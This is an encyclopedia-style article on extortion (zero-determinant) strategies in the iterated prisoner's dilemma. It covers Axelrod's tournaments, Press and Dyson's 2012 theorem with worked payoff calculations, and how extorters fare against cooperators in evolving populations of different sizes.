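# Extortion strategies in evolutionary prisoner's dilemma tournaments

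## The iterated prisoner's dilemma and evolutionary tournaments before 2012

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a player a higher score whatever the other player does, but two defectors each score lower than two cooperators. In the iterated (repeated) version, the same two players meet many times and can respond to earlier moves. In an evolutionary tournament, a population of strategies plays the repeated game, and those with higher scores leave more copies in the next generation. Researchers have used such tournaments since about 1980 to study how cooperation can arise among self-interested players.

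Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, described simple strategies that force an unequal split on the opponent. An extortion strategy keeps its gain over the mutual-defection payoff at a fixed multiple of the opponent's gain over that payoff. Under evolution, it can do well in very small populations, in slowly evolving populations that face quickly evolving ones, and where many opponents are exploitable, but it usually fails in a large single population.

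### The game and its payoffs

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation. Albert Tucker later named it and recast the payoffs as prison sentences for two suspects who can each stay silent or inform on the other. The payoffs below come from Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Each cell gives the row player's points first.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
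|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The usual letters for the payoffs are T for the temptation to defect (5), R for the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). Defecting earns more than cooperating whether the other player cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0), but two players who both defect get 1 point each when they could have had 3. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the general conditions as T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The second inequality means that two players earn less by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. With these payoffs, taking turns averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

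Repetition encourages cooperation only if the players don't know which round will be the last. In a known final round, defecting can't affect later play, so both players defect. Because that outcome is already settled, they also defect in the round before, and so on back to the first. When the end is unknown, defecting now can reduce a player's later payoffs. Axelrod used a number w between 0 and 1 for the weight of each round relative to the one before. It can also stand for the probability that the two players meet again. Three points in every round are then worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, or 3/(1 − w).

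Tit for tat (TFT) cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Steady cooperation against TFT earns 3/(1 − w). Steady defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, a total of 5 + w/(1 − w), which is larger only if w is below 1/2. Alternating defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, a total of 5/(1 − w²), which beats steady cooperation if w is below 2/3. Because TFT's move depends only on the other player's last move, Axelrod could show that no other strategies need checking. If w is at least 2/3, no strategy does better against TFT than steady cooperation.

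Repetition does not guarantee cooperation, though. A population of unconditional defectors is stable at every value of w, since a lone cooperator gains nothing there. When w is high, no strategy does best against all others. The best reply to a player who always defects is to defect, but the best reply to one who cooperates until the first defection, and never again afterwards, is to cooperate throughout.

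### Axelrod's two tournaments

Game theorists could not derive a winning strategy from theory, so Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, held a tournament to which they submitted fourteen programs. Axelrod (1980) reported the results in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random, in games of 200 rounds. Two programs that always cooperated would earn 600 points each per game, and two that always defected would earn 200 each. TFT, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the simplest entry and won with an average of 504 points per game.

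The top eight programs were all what Axelrod called nice, meaning that they never defected first, except sometimes in the last few moves. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the rest averaged 401. JOSS, one of the lower-ranked programs, played like TFT but defected 10 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated. In a game against TFT, its first unprovoked defection, on move six, led the two programs to retaliate alternately. A second, on move 25, led to mutual defection for the rest of the game. JOSS won by 241 to 236, but both scores were far below the 600 points each program would have earned if both had cooperated throughout. JOSS finished twelfth of fifteen in the tournament.

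*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the second tournament, which researchers reproduced in 2025. The 62 entrants, from six countries, had the full analysis of the first tournament. Each move now had a 0.346 percent chance of being the last, so strategies could not exploit a known final move. TFT won again.

Some entrants in the second tournament had concluded from the first that forgiving strategies do well, and others that forgiving opponents can be exploited. Tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. It came 24th in the second, partly because of programs like TESTER, which opened with a defection and kept exploiting any opponent that failed to retaliate. TESTER considerably lowered the scores of the programs it exploited, and itself finished 46th.

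Axelrod turned the results into advice: don't envy the other player's success, don't defect first, return both cooperation and defection, and don't be too clever. The evidence is stronger for reciprocity in general than for TFT in particular. At least three other programs would have beaten TFT in the first tournament if entered. But when Axelrod reweighted the second tournament in six ways to change the mix of opponents, TFT won five times and came second once.

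### Strategies that remember one round

TFT's success with so little memory led many researchers to concentrate on memory-one strategies. A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In the table, CD means that the player cooperated and the opponent defected, and DC means the reverse.

| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
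|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC (always cooperate) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AllD (always defect) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TFT | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous TFT | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| JOSS | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Generous TFT cooperates after an opponent's defection with probability q. WSLS repeats its last move after a good payoff (3 or 5) and changes it after a bad one (0 or 1). AllD can exploit this rule. Against AllD, WSLS alternates between cooperating, which gets it 0, and defecting, which gets it 1, so it averages half a point a round while AllD averages 3.

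### One generation of an evolutionary tournament

Suppose a population has two AllC players, three AllD and five TFT. Each player plays a 200-round match against each of the other nine, with no mistakes. In any match between two players who are AllC or TFT, each earns 600 points. When two AllD players meet, each earns 200. AllD earns 1,000 points against AllC, which gets nothing. Against TFT, AllD earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the remaining 199, so it finishes with 204 points to TFT's 199.

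| Strategy | Matches won | Drawn | Lost | Total score of each player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3,600 |
| AllD | 7 | 2 | 0 | 3,420 |
| TFT | 0 | 6 | 3 | 4,197 |

Always Defect (AllD) never loses a match but comes last in the tournament. Tit for Tat (TFT) comes first, although it can never outscore its opponent in a match because it never defects more often than the opponent has.

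Players then reproduce according to their total scores. If the number of offspring is proportional to the score, TFT's expected share of the population rises from 50 to about 55 percent, while AllD's drops from 30 to 27 and AllC's from 20 to 19. A few of the offspring mutate, receiving a strategy other than their parent's, possibly one that nobody in the population has played before. The new generation plays its matches and the cycle starts again.

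A different mix of players can favour exploitation. If two of the TFT players are replaced with AllC, giving four AllC, three AllD and three TFT, AllD comes first with 5,012 points against TFT's 4,197. But AllC's share of the population then shrinks, which lowers AllD's score. Axelrod saw this happen when he simulated a thousand generations of his second tournament. He called the simulation ecological rather than evolutionary because it left out mutation. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, gained ground for about two hundred generations by exploiting weak programs. It declined as those programs died out, and was extinct by the thousandth generation.

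In a population of two, the player that wins the match is always more likely to reproduce, because its opponent is its only rival. AllD, for example, beats TFT by 204 points to 199. In a larger population, a player can beat every opponent it meets and still fall behind, because those opponents also earn points from one another.

### Invasion, takeover and the Moran process

In Axelrod's simulation, each strategy's score fully determined how its share of the population changed. In a finite population, chance also matters, and the Moran process is the standard way to model it. At each step, one individual, chosen with equal probability, dies, and one reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness. The offspring replaces the dead individual, so the population size stays constant. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* adds two common refinements. Mutations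 are so rare that at most two strategies are present at once, and each individual has a baseline fitness independent of the game, which lets the modeller set how strongly scores affect reproduction. Offspring usually inherit only their parent's strategy. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, for example, they inherit none of its knowledge or history.

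Invasion and takeover are different events in such a model. In Axelrod's definition, a newcomer invades if it scores more against the natives than the natives score against each other. It takes over when its descendants have replaced everyone else, which biologists call fixation. *The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models* explains that without further mutation, every newcomer's line ends in either takeover or extinction. Chance can displace even a strategy that is stable in theory, so the useful measure is the probability of takeover. In a population of N individuals whose scores don't affect reproduction, a single newcomer takes over with probability 1/N. Selection favours the newcomer if its probability of takeover is higher than that.

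For ten players, let r₁ be a native's total score divided by a newcomer's when there is one newcomer, r₂ the same ratio when there are two, and so on up to r₉. If fitness equals total score, the probability of takeover is

1 / (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂⋯r₉).

When all scores are equal, every term is 1 and the result is 1/10. If one AllD player competes with nine TFT players in the 200-round matches used above, AllD totals 1,836 points and each TFT player 4,999, so r₁ is about 2.7. The whole sum gives AllD roughly 1 chance in 700.

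In the reverse case, one TFT player among nine AllD players totals 1,791 points against their 1,804, so by Axelrod's definition it cannot invade. Yet its chance of taking over is about 24 percent, more than twice the neutral figure. If it reproduces by chance, the two TFT players each earn 600 points from their match with each other, while every other match earns each player about 200. Axelrod had reached a similar conclusion without relying on chance, by letting newcomers arrive in clusters. At w = 0.9, TFT players outscore a population of AllD if at least 5 percent of their meetings are with one another.

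### Three disturbances called noise

In writing on these tournaments, "noise" can mean errors in play, mutation or changes in the environment. These act at different points and can have different effects, so a claim that a strategy "survives noise" means little unless the reader knows which kind is meant.

During a match, a player may make the opposite of the move it intended (an execution error) or misread the other player's move (a perception error). After one error of either kind, two TFT players take turns retaliating and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3, until another error leads them to mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1 percent chance of misperceiving each move. Defection became more common, but TFT still won because many of its rivals were even less forgiving.

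Mutation changes which strategies are in the population, not how a match is played. A TFT player that never makes a mistake can still have an AllD child. Mutation is easy to confuse with errors in play. A Quanta Magazine article on this research defines noise as a random change of strategy that stands in for genetic mutation, and credits it with the replacement of TFT by generous TFT. But generous TFT provides a way out of mistaken retaliation, which is a problem caused by errors in play.

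A change in the environment, such as a shift in the payoffs or in the expected length of a match, alters the game for every player at once. If w, the probability of another round, falls from 0.9 to 0.6, a player who alternates defection and cooperation against TFT earns about 7.8 points in all, while a steady cooperator earns 7.5. A population of TFT players that was safe before can now be invaded, although no player has made an error and no strategy has mutated.

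### What researchers believed in 2011

*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* lists TFT, generous TFT and then WSLS as successive champions, all of them largely cooperative. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) supported WSLS with simulations of probabilistic strategies under mutation and selection. However, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) showed in *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation* that a mixed population of memory-one strategies can keep oscillating, sometimes chaotically, with the overall level of cooperation rising and falling.

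The general mood was still optimistic about cooperation. The biologist and mathematician Martin Nowak told Quanta Magazine that successful strategies tend to be "the ones that don't try to take advantage of another person". Programs that did try, such as JOSS, TESTER and HARRINGTON, had won many matches but had no lasting success.

Game theorists knew that repeated play could produce unequal results. The folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, shows that if the game lasts long enough, many outcomes become equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In most of these equilibria one player earns more than the other, as *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* points out. But an unequal equilibrium lasts only while the poorer player also keeps to its strategy. Hardly anyone supposed that one player, remembering only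 the previous round, could fix the terms of the split whatever the other did. According to Press and Dyson, people generally assumed that no such simple strategy existed.

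## 2012: strategies that force an unequal split

William Press, a computer scientist and biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, was looking for something else when he came across strategies that force an unequal split. He described the discovery in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), a discussion on the website Edge. He had written a program to search for pairs of memory-one strategies that neither player would gain by abandoning. The program kept crashing at different points, and he noticed that they all lay on a plane. The program relied on a player's strategy always affecting that player's own score, which was false at those points. Press took the puzzle to the physicist Freeman Dyson, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, who emailed him the general result a day later.

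### Two players as a four-state chain

The players are X and Y, and each outcome lists X's move first. X's four probabilities of cooperating are p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD, and Y has four of its own.

The players choose independently. If X cooperates after CC with probability p and Y with probability q, the next outcome is CC with probability pq, CD with probability p(1 − q), DC with probability (1 − p)q and DD with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The same rule applies after the other three outcomes. Since each round depends only on the one before, the match is a Markov chain with four states. In a long match the chain normally settles into spending a fixed share of rounds in each state. (A few strategies built from zeros and ones are exceptions, because the opening moves then affect the whole match.) With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the average scores per round are

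s_X = 3v_CC + 5v_DC + v_DD

s_Y = 3v_CC + 5v_CD + v_DD

where v_CC is the share of rounds in state CC, and so on.

All eight probabilities affect these shares, but Press and Dyson found that X alone can fix a relation between the two players' scores. They showed that any weighted sum of the four shares is proportional to a determinant, a number computed from a square table of numbers. One column of this table contains only X's probabilities, another contains only Y's, and a third contains the weights. A determinant is zero whenever one column is a multiple of another, so X can make the weighted sum zero, whatever Y does, by making its column a multiple of the weights column. If the weights come from the payoffs, this fixes a straight-line relation between the two scores. Press and Dyson called such strategies zero-determinant (ZD) strategies.

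### A proof without determinants

*Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) gives a shorter proof that also shows how long a match has to be. The proof tracks only the probability that X cooperates.

After CC, X has just cooperated and will cooperate again with probability p_CC, so its probability of cooperating changes by p_CC − 1. After CD, the change is p_CD − 1. After DC and DD, where X has just defected, the changes are p_DC and p_DD. The expected changes over a whole match add up to X's probability of cooperating at the end minus its probability at the start, because the probabilities in between cancel. The total is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1 however many rounds the players play.

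X can now choose the four changes. Suppose it wants its gain over the mutual-defection payoff to be three times Y's. It works out "X's gain minus three times Y's gain" for each outcome and makes the change in its probability of cooperating proportional to the result. Here X divides by 26:

| Outcome | X's gain | Y's gain | X's gain − 3 × Y's gain | Change in X's probability | X cooperates next with probability |
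|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | −4/26 | 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | −13/26 | 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The changes add up to something between −1 and 1, so the fourth column adds up to something between −26 and 26. In a 200-round match, then, X's average gain is within 0.13 points of three times Y's average gain. As the match gets longer, the discrepancy per round shrinks towards zero. (These are expected scores. Luck can push a particular match further from the line.)

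The proof does not depend on how Y chooses its moves, so the relation holds even if Y remembers a thousand rounds or changes its strategy on every move. Press and Dyson proved both points separately, showing that any strategy with a longer memory earns exactly what some memory-one strategy would have earned against X.

The general extortion relation is

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P)

where the extortion factor χ (chi) is greater than 1. The same steps as in the table give the four probabilities:

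- p_CC = 1 − φ(χ − 1)(R − P)
- p_CD = 1 − φ[(P − S) + χ(T − P)]
- p_DC = φ[(T − P) + χ(P − S)]
- p_DD = 0

The number φ (phi) sets how strongly X reacts to each outcome. It must be positive and small enough to keep all four probabilities between 0 and 1. At χ = 3 and the usual payoffs, it can be at most 1/13, and the table uses half that value. The scores follow the relation more closely when φ is larger, because the total discrepancy can't exceed 1/φ points. Every χ has a φ that works, so the theorem puts no upper limit on the extortion factor.

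Tit for tat (TFT) belongs to the same family. With χ = 1 and φ = 1/5, the four probabilities are 1, 0, 1 and 0, which is TFT. It forces the two scores to be equal in the long run, and its total can never differ from its opponent's by more than 1/φ = 5 points. AllD reaches that limit when it beats TFT by 204 points to 199 in a 200-round match. Press called TFT "mathemagical" because he did not find it at all obvious that copying the other player's last move would equalise the scores.

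With other weights, X can hold Y's score at any value from 1 to 3, though it cannot fix its own. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak wrote in the Edge discussion that they had already known about strategies that fix the opponent's score, but not about the much larger family these belong to. Replacing P with R in the extortion relation gives the generous strategies, which other researchers soon described.

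### What an extorter earns

Take the χ = 3 extorter from the table and let it play AllC. Y always cooperates, so only CC and DC can occur. Let c be the share of rounds that end in CC. The extorter cooperates in 11/13 of the rounds that follow CC and in 7/26 of those that follow DC, so in the long run

c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c).

Subtracting (11/13)c from both sides gives (4/26)c = (7/26)(1 − c), so 4c = 7(1 − c) and c = 7/11. The remaining 4/11 of rounds end in DC. The extorter averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, about 3.73 points a round, and AllC averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, about 1.91. Subtracting the 1 point each would get from mutual defection leaves gains of 30/11 and 10/11, a ratio of three to one.

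Against win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), mutual cooperation dies out. The match spends 7/33 of its rounds in CD, 13/33 in DC and 13/33 in DD.

| Opponent | Extorter's score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|
| AllC | 41/11 (3.73) | 21/11 (1.91) |
| WSLS | 26/11 (2.36) | 16/11 (1.45) |
| AllD | 1 | 1 |
| TFT | 1 | 1 |
| Another χ = 3 extorter | 1 | 1 |

The last three rows are the same because AllD, TFT and the extorter never cooperate after mutual defection. Once the extorter and any of these opponents, including a second extorter, both defect in the same round, they defect for the rest of the match. Against TFT, a match that starts with mutual cooperation reaches this point after about nine more rounds on average. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) explains that two extorters end up with no surplus over mutual defection because each insists on the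 larger share of it.

In the long run, the extorter never scores less than its opponent, but it doesn't necessarily score well. Even against AllC, it earns less than AllD, which would get 5 points a round. Its advantage over AllD is that its opponent earns more by cooperating than by defecting. An opponent that can learn has no reason to keep cooperating with AllD.

### Why a climbing opponent gives in

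Suppose X's strategy stays fixed while Y adjusts its own in small steps, keeping any change that raises Y's score and ignoring X's score. Press and Dyson called a player like Y an evolutionary player.

Y's score can only move along the line that X has set, so X gains three points for every point Y gains. Y's best reply is to cooperate in every round (AllC), which limits the outcomes to CC and DC and puts Y's score at the top of the line.

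Even if Y starts out always defecting, which leaves both players with 1 point a round, it has a reason to move towards cooperation. If Y cooperates once after mutual defection, it gets 0 points instead of 1 in that round. The extorter then cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26. If it does, and Y has gone back to defecting, the extorter keeps cooperating with probability 1/2 each round, so its cooperation lasts two rounds on average. Y gets 5 points instead of 1 in each of those rounds. Its expected gain is 7/26 × 2 × 4, or about 2.15 points, which is more than the 1 point it loses by cooperating, so Y takes this first small step. The extorter's expected net gain from the same episode is about 3.46 points, three times Y's 1.15.

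Press and Dyson tested the rest of the climb by simulation. With χ = 5, they ran ten climbs that differed in how easily Y could change each of its four probabilities. All ten ended at the maximum, where X scores 3.94 and Y scores 1.59, as did many more runs. They had no proof that a climbing player always reaches the maximum.

*Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (Mirani and McAvoy, 2021) reports that Chen and Zinger later proved that every path along which Y's score keeps rising ends in full cooperation, provided that 2P < S + T < 2R. The usual payoffs satisfy this condition, since 2 < 5 < 6. Simulations in *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2021) also ended in full cooperation, even when the learner took large steps.

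The condition on the payoffs matters. Mirani and McAvoy tried T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, which is still a prisoner's dilemma, but mutual defection earns almost as much as mutual cooperation. They ran climbing opponents from 100 random starting points against each of 100 ZD strategies, nearly all of them extortionate. Against every strategy, some opponents ended at mutual defection, about 15 percent on average. A strategy that isn't exactly ZD can do much worse, even with the usual payoffs. In one bad case, about 61 percent of climbing opponents settled on repeated defection, which left the fixed player with 0.99 points a round when it could have had 3.29.

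### An opponent who understands

If Y realises that X chose its strategy and could change it, Y can refuse to cooperate in the hope that X will lower χ. Press and Dyson described a player who realises this as having a theory of mind.

This turns the match into an ultimatum game, an experiment in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Here X proposes χ, and Y rejects it by defecting until both players earn 1 point a round. At χ = 3, Y loses 10/11 of a point per round compared with full cooperation, and X loses 30/11.

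Refusal can work if X is watching, because X may decide that a smaller share is better than none. If X has fixed its strategy and, in Press and Dyson's phrase, "gone to lunch", holding out only hurts Y. X also has a reason to keep χ moderate from the start. At χ = 10, full cooperation earns Y only 1.31 points a round, and as χ grows Y's best score falls towards 1, where cooperating gains it nothing. X's own best score never exceeds 13/3 (about 4.33).

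If both players know about ZD strategies, they have a better option: each can set the other's score to 3, so that neither can raise its own score by defecting. Press compared this to an enforceable treaty, in which each side can lower the other's score if its own drops.

Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that tit-for-tat (TFT) already behaves like a player who refuses extortion. It has no theory of mind, but it also doesn't adjust its strategy to raise its own score. Its rule leads to mutual defection against an extorter, and it would return to cooperation if the extorter switched to a fairer strategy.

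### What "extortion" means here

X's strategy consists of four numbers, and an exact algebraic relation between them makes it extortionate. Extortion ordinarily involves a threat, but the players in this model cannot send messages, and Y may never find out that the relation exists. A player that adjusts its strategy to raise its score notices only that some changes raise the score and others lower it.

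The definition also does not refer to motives. A computer program, an animal or a gene could carry the strategy without intending to exploit anyone. But the pattern of play resembles extortion, because X punishes Y for defecting by cooperating less afterwards, and rewards Y for cooperating just enough to make it worthwhile, while keeping most of the benefit.

An extorter can also look fairly cooperative. The χ = 3 extorter cooperates in 64 percent of its rounds with AllC, so an observer who saw only a few rounds could easily mistake it for a cooperative player that sometimes defects by accident.

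### Limits of the theorem

The original theorem applies to averages over an endless match. Ueda's 26-point bound applies to matches with a fixed number of rounds, but in a ten-round match a 26-point discrepancy could exceed everything the players have gained.

Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, work out exactly which relations a player can enforce on expected scores when any round may be the last. With the usual payoffs, extortion by a factor of χ is possible if the probability of another round is at least (2χ + 3)/(4χ + 1). For χ = 3 that is 9/13, or an average match of 3.25 rounds. Larger factors can be enforced in even shorter matches. The extorter has to adjust its probabilities of cooperating to the expected length. It also has to open with a defection, because cooperating even once with AllD would put it behind. At χ = 1 the required probability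 is 1, so no strategy can guarantee equal scores unless the match is endless. TFT, for example, never recovers the points it loses when its opponent defects first.

Dimou and McAvoy also show that a longer memory would not allow more control. A player can enforce any relation by remembering one round that it could enforce by remembering the whole match, as long as it tracks the probability with which it cooperated as well as the other player's move. Their method also covers looser constraints, such as keeping the scores on one side of a line.

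All these results assume that players carry out their moves as intended and see each other's moves correctly. Errors can break the relation. For example, an extorter that sometimes cooperates by accident will lose to AllD.

The title of Press and Dyson's paper described strategies that "dominate any evolutionary opponent", and the writer William Poundstone concluded on Edge that "cleverness and unfairness triumph after all". Shulman objected that TFT had won tournaments, not individual matches, and that Press and Dyson had studied one player facing one opponent.

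Sigmund and Nowak made a related complaint about the word "evolutionary". They wrote that Press and Dyson's opponent adapts, but a single player cannot evolve, because only populations do. As a successful strategy spreads through a population, it meets itself more often, and two extorters who play each other earn 1 point each per round.

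## 2012 to 2013: extortion tested in tournaments and single populations

Press and Dyson published their theorem in May 2012. By June, Stewart and Plotkin had entered the new strategies in a variant of Axelrod's tournament (*Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2012). Over the next year and a half, several groups tested the strategies in evolving populations.

### Nineteen strategies, two rankings

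The tournament had 19 entrants, including AllC, AllD, TFT, generous TFT, WSLS, a random player, and Grim, which cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects for the rest of the match. Several "probers" defected early in a match to see how the opponent would respond. Two entrants were ZD strategies, the extortionate Extort-2 and the generous ZDGTFT-2.

Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments*, part of the documentation for an open-source library of strategies, gives most of the ranks. These are some of them:

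| Strategy | Rank by average score | Rank by matches won |
|---|---|---|
| ZDGTFT-2 | 1 | 16 |
| Generous TFT | 2 | 18 |
| Hard Prober | 5 | 6 |
| WSLS | 7 | 13 |
| Random | 8 | 8 |
| Grim | 10 | 11 |
| Hard Majority | 13 | 5 |
| JOSS | 16 | 4 |
| Extort-2 | 18 | 2 |

Extort-2 won more matches than all but one of its rivals and still finished next to last by score, ten places below a player that moved at random. The library's programmers had to guess how some of the entrants worked, because the original paper did not fully describe them. It is clear how the two ZD strategies worked, however, since four probabilities define each of them:

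| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extort-2 | 8/9 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| ZDGTFT-2 | 1 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/4 |

Extort-2 is an extorter with χ = 2, so its gain above 1 point a round is twice its opponent's. ZDGTFT-2 enforces s_X − 3 = 2(s_Y − 3). If the two players score less than the 3 points they would get from mutual cooperation, ZDGTFT-2 falls short by twice as much as its opponent.

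The probabilities determine the average score per round in a long match without errors. Each cell lists the ZD strategy's score first.

| Opponent | Extort-2, opponent | ZDGTFT-2, opponent |
|---|---|---|
| AllC | 3.50, 2.25 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| AllD | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.78, 1.89 |
| TFT | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| WSLS | 2.25, 1.63 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| Extort-2 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.67, 2.33 |
| ZDGTFT-2 | 2.33, 1.67 | 3.00, 3.00 |

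ZDGTFT-2 averages 2.41 points over the six matches and Extort-2 only 1.85, even though Extort-2 loses to none of these opponents and ZDGTFT-2 beats none. Much of the difference arises because Extort-2 never cooperates after mutual defection, while ZDGTFT-2 does so a quarter of the time, which is enough to restore cooperation with any opponent that reciprocates.

Dyson drew the opposite lesson from the two rankings. In the Press and Dyson discussion on Edge, he wrote that the strategy with the best score was the worst for evolution, and that "cooperation loses and defection wins". But winning matches is enough for evolutionary success only in a population of two. In a larger population, reproduction depends on total score, and Extort-2's was low.

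The result for ZDGTFT-2 does not depend on that particular list of entrants. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) added Stewart and Plotkin's strategies to the programs submitted to Axelrod. ZDGTFT-2 came first again, with an average of 2.834 points a round, and TFT came fourth with 2.812. The other ZD strategies were scattered through the ranking, so the benefit of fixing a relation between the scores evidently depends a great deal on which relation a player fixes.

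### Meeting one's own copies

A strategy faces a fixed set of opponents in a round robin, but in an evolving population its opponents change as strategies spread. On Edge, Sigmund and Nowak based their objection to extortion on this difference, and Adami and Hintze (2012) turned that objection into a calculation in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*.

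They used the biologist John Maynard Smith's definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy. Write E(I, J) for the score that strategy I gets against strategy J. Strategy I is stable if, for every other strategy J, one of these holds:

- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

The first condition compares what residents earn against one another with what a rare newcomer earns against them. If those payoffs are equal, the second condition compares how the two strategies do against the newcomer. Neither condition compares I's score with J's in a match between them.

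Extorters earn E(I, I) = 1 against one another. An AllC newcomer loses every match against them by a wide margin but earns (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ), which is always more than 1, so no extorter with a finite χ is stable.

Adami and Hintze's simulations used a different kind of ZD strategy, which holds every opponent's score at 2 points. Against WSLS this strategy averages about 2.45, so it wins every match. But it also holds its own copies to 2, while two WSLS players earn 3 each. In the equations for a very large population, WSLS drove it to extinction whether it started with 10 percent of the population or 90 percent. Simulations with 1,024 players, in which each player met eight random opponents, gave much the same result.

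This kind of ZD strategy can defeat some cooperators. One opponent, a very forgiving strategy that cooperated 42 percent of the time after mutual defection, earned 2.11 points against its own copies. The ZD strategy earned 2.125 against that opponent, a slight edge when only the two were present. But when Adami and Hintze started with a population entirely of the ZD strategy and allowed mutation, the population evolved into the forgiving cooperator. The ZD strategy depends on an exact relation among its four probabilities, and a mutation to any of them usually breaks that relation, so its offspring tend not to be ZD strategies. Adami and Hintze concluded that such strategies are unstable in this sense as well as failing Maynard Smith's test.

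Extorters score poorly against each other. They could avoid this by recognising one another and cooperating, though Adami and Hintze expected rivals to evolve countermeasures.

### How small a population has to be

Maynard Smith's conditions assume a population so large that a single newcomer doesn't affect the residents' scores. In a small population it does, which gives extorters a chance.

As an illustration, take N players who each play one long match against every other player. One is a mutant and the other N − 1 are extorters. Suppose the mutant gains s points a round above the mutual-defection payoff in each match. Each extorter gains χs from its match with the mutant and nothing from its N − 2 matches with other extorters, so its average gain is χs/(N − 1). The mutant has the higher score if

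s > χs/(N − 1), which is the same as N > χ + 1.

The size of s cancels out, so with χ = 3, any mutant that gains something from extorters outscores them in a population of five or more, ties with them in a population of four and scores less than them in a smaller one. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013) give the same threshold for WSLS in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma games*. Above it, WSLS players outscore extorters whatever the mix of the two.

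The reverse case is a single χ = 3 extorter among residents that play another strategy. The next table uses the match scores from the previous section. Its first column of scores is for one AllC mutant among extorters, and the other two are for one extorter among WSLS or AllC players.

| N | Each extorter, when the AllC mutant scores 1.91 | Each WSLS player, when the extorter scores 2.36 | Each AllC player, when the extorter scores 3.73 |
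|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.73 | 1.45 | 1.91 |
| 3 | 2.36 | 2.23 | 2.45 |
| 4 | 1.91 | 2.48 | 2.64 |
| 5 | 1.68 | 2.61 | 2.73 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 2.83 | 2.88 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 2.98 | 2.99 |

A lone extorter outscores WSLS players only if the population size N is 2 or 3. In larger populations the WSLS players earn too much from one another. A lone extorter outscores AllC players at any population size, because it earns 3.73 points a round and no AllC player can earn more than 3.

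Even then, extortion doesn't take over a large population. In a very large population of AllC and χ = 3 extorters, the two strategies score equally when four players in nine are extorters, with everyone averaging about 2.52 points. Hilbe and colleagues found the same kind of coexistence in their model, and showed that AllD can invade it. With the payoffs used here, an AllD newcomer would average 3.22 points, because it scores 5 against every AllC player. Extorters can therefore exploit unconditional cooperators for a long time only if no more exploitative strategy enters the population.

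A larger χ protects extorters in larger populations. At χ = 100, no mutant outscores them until the population exceeds 101. But extorters still earn just 1 point a round from each other, and an AllC mutant earns only about 0.03 points more than that against them.

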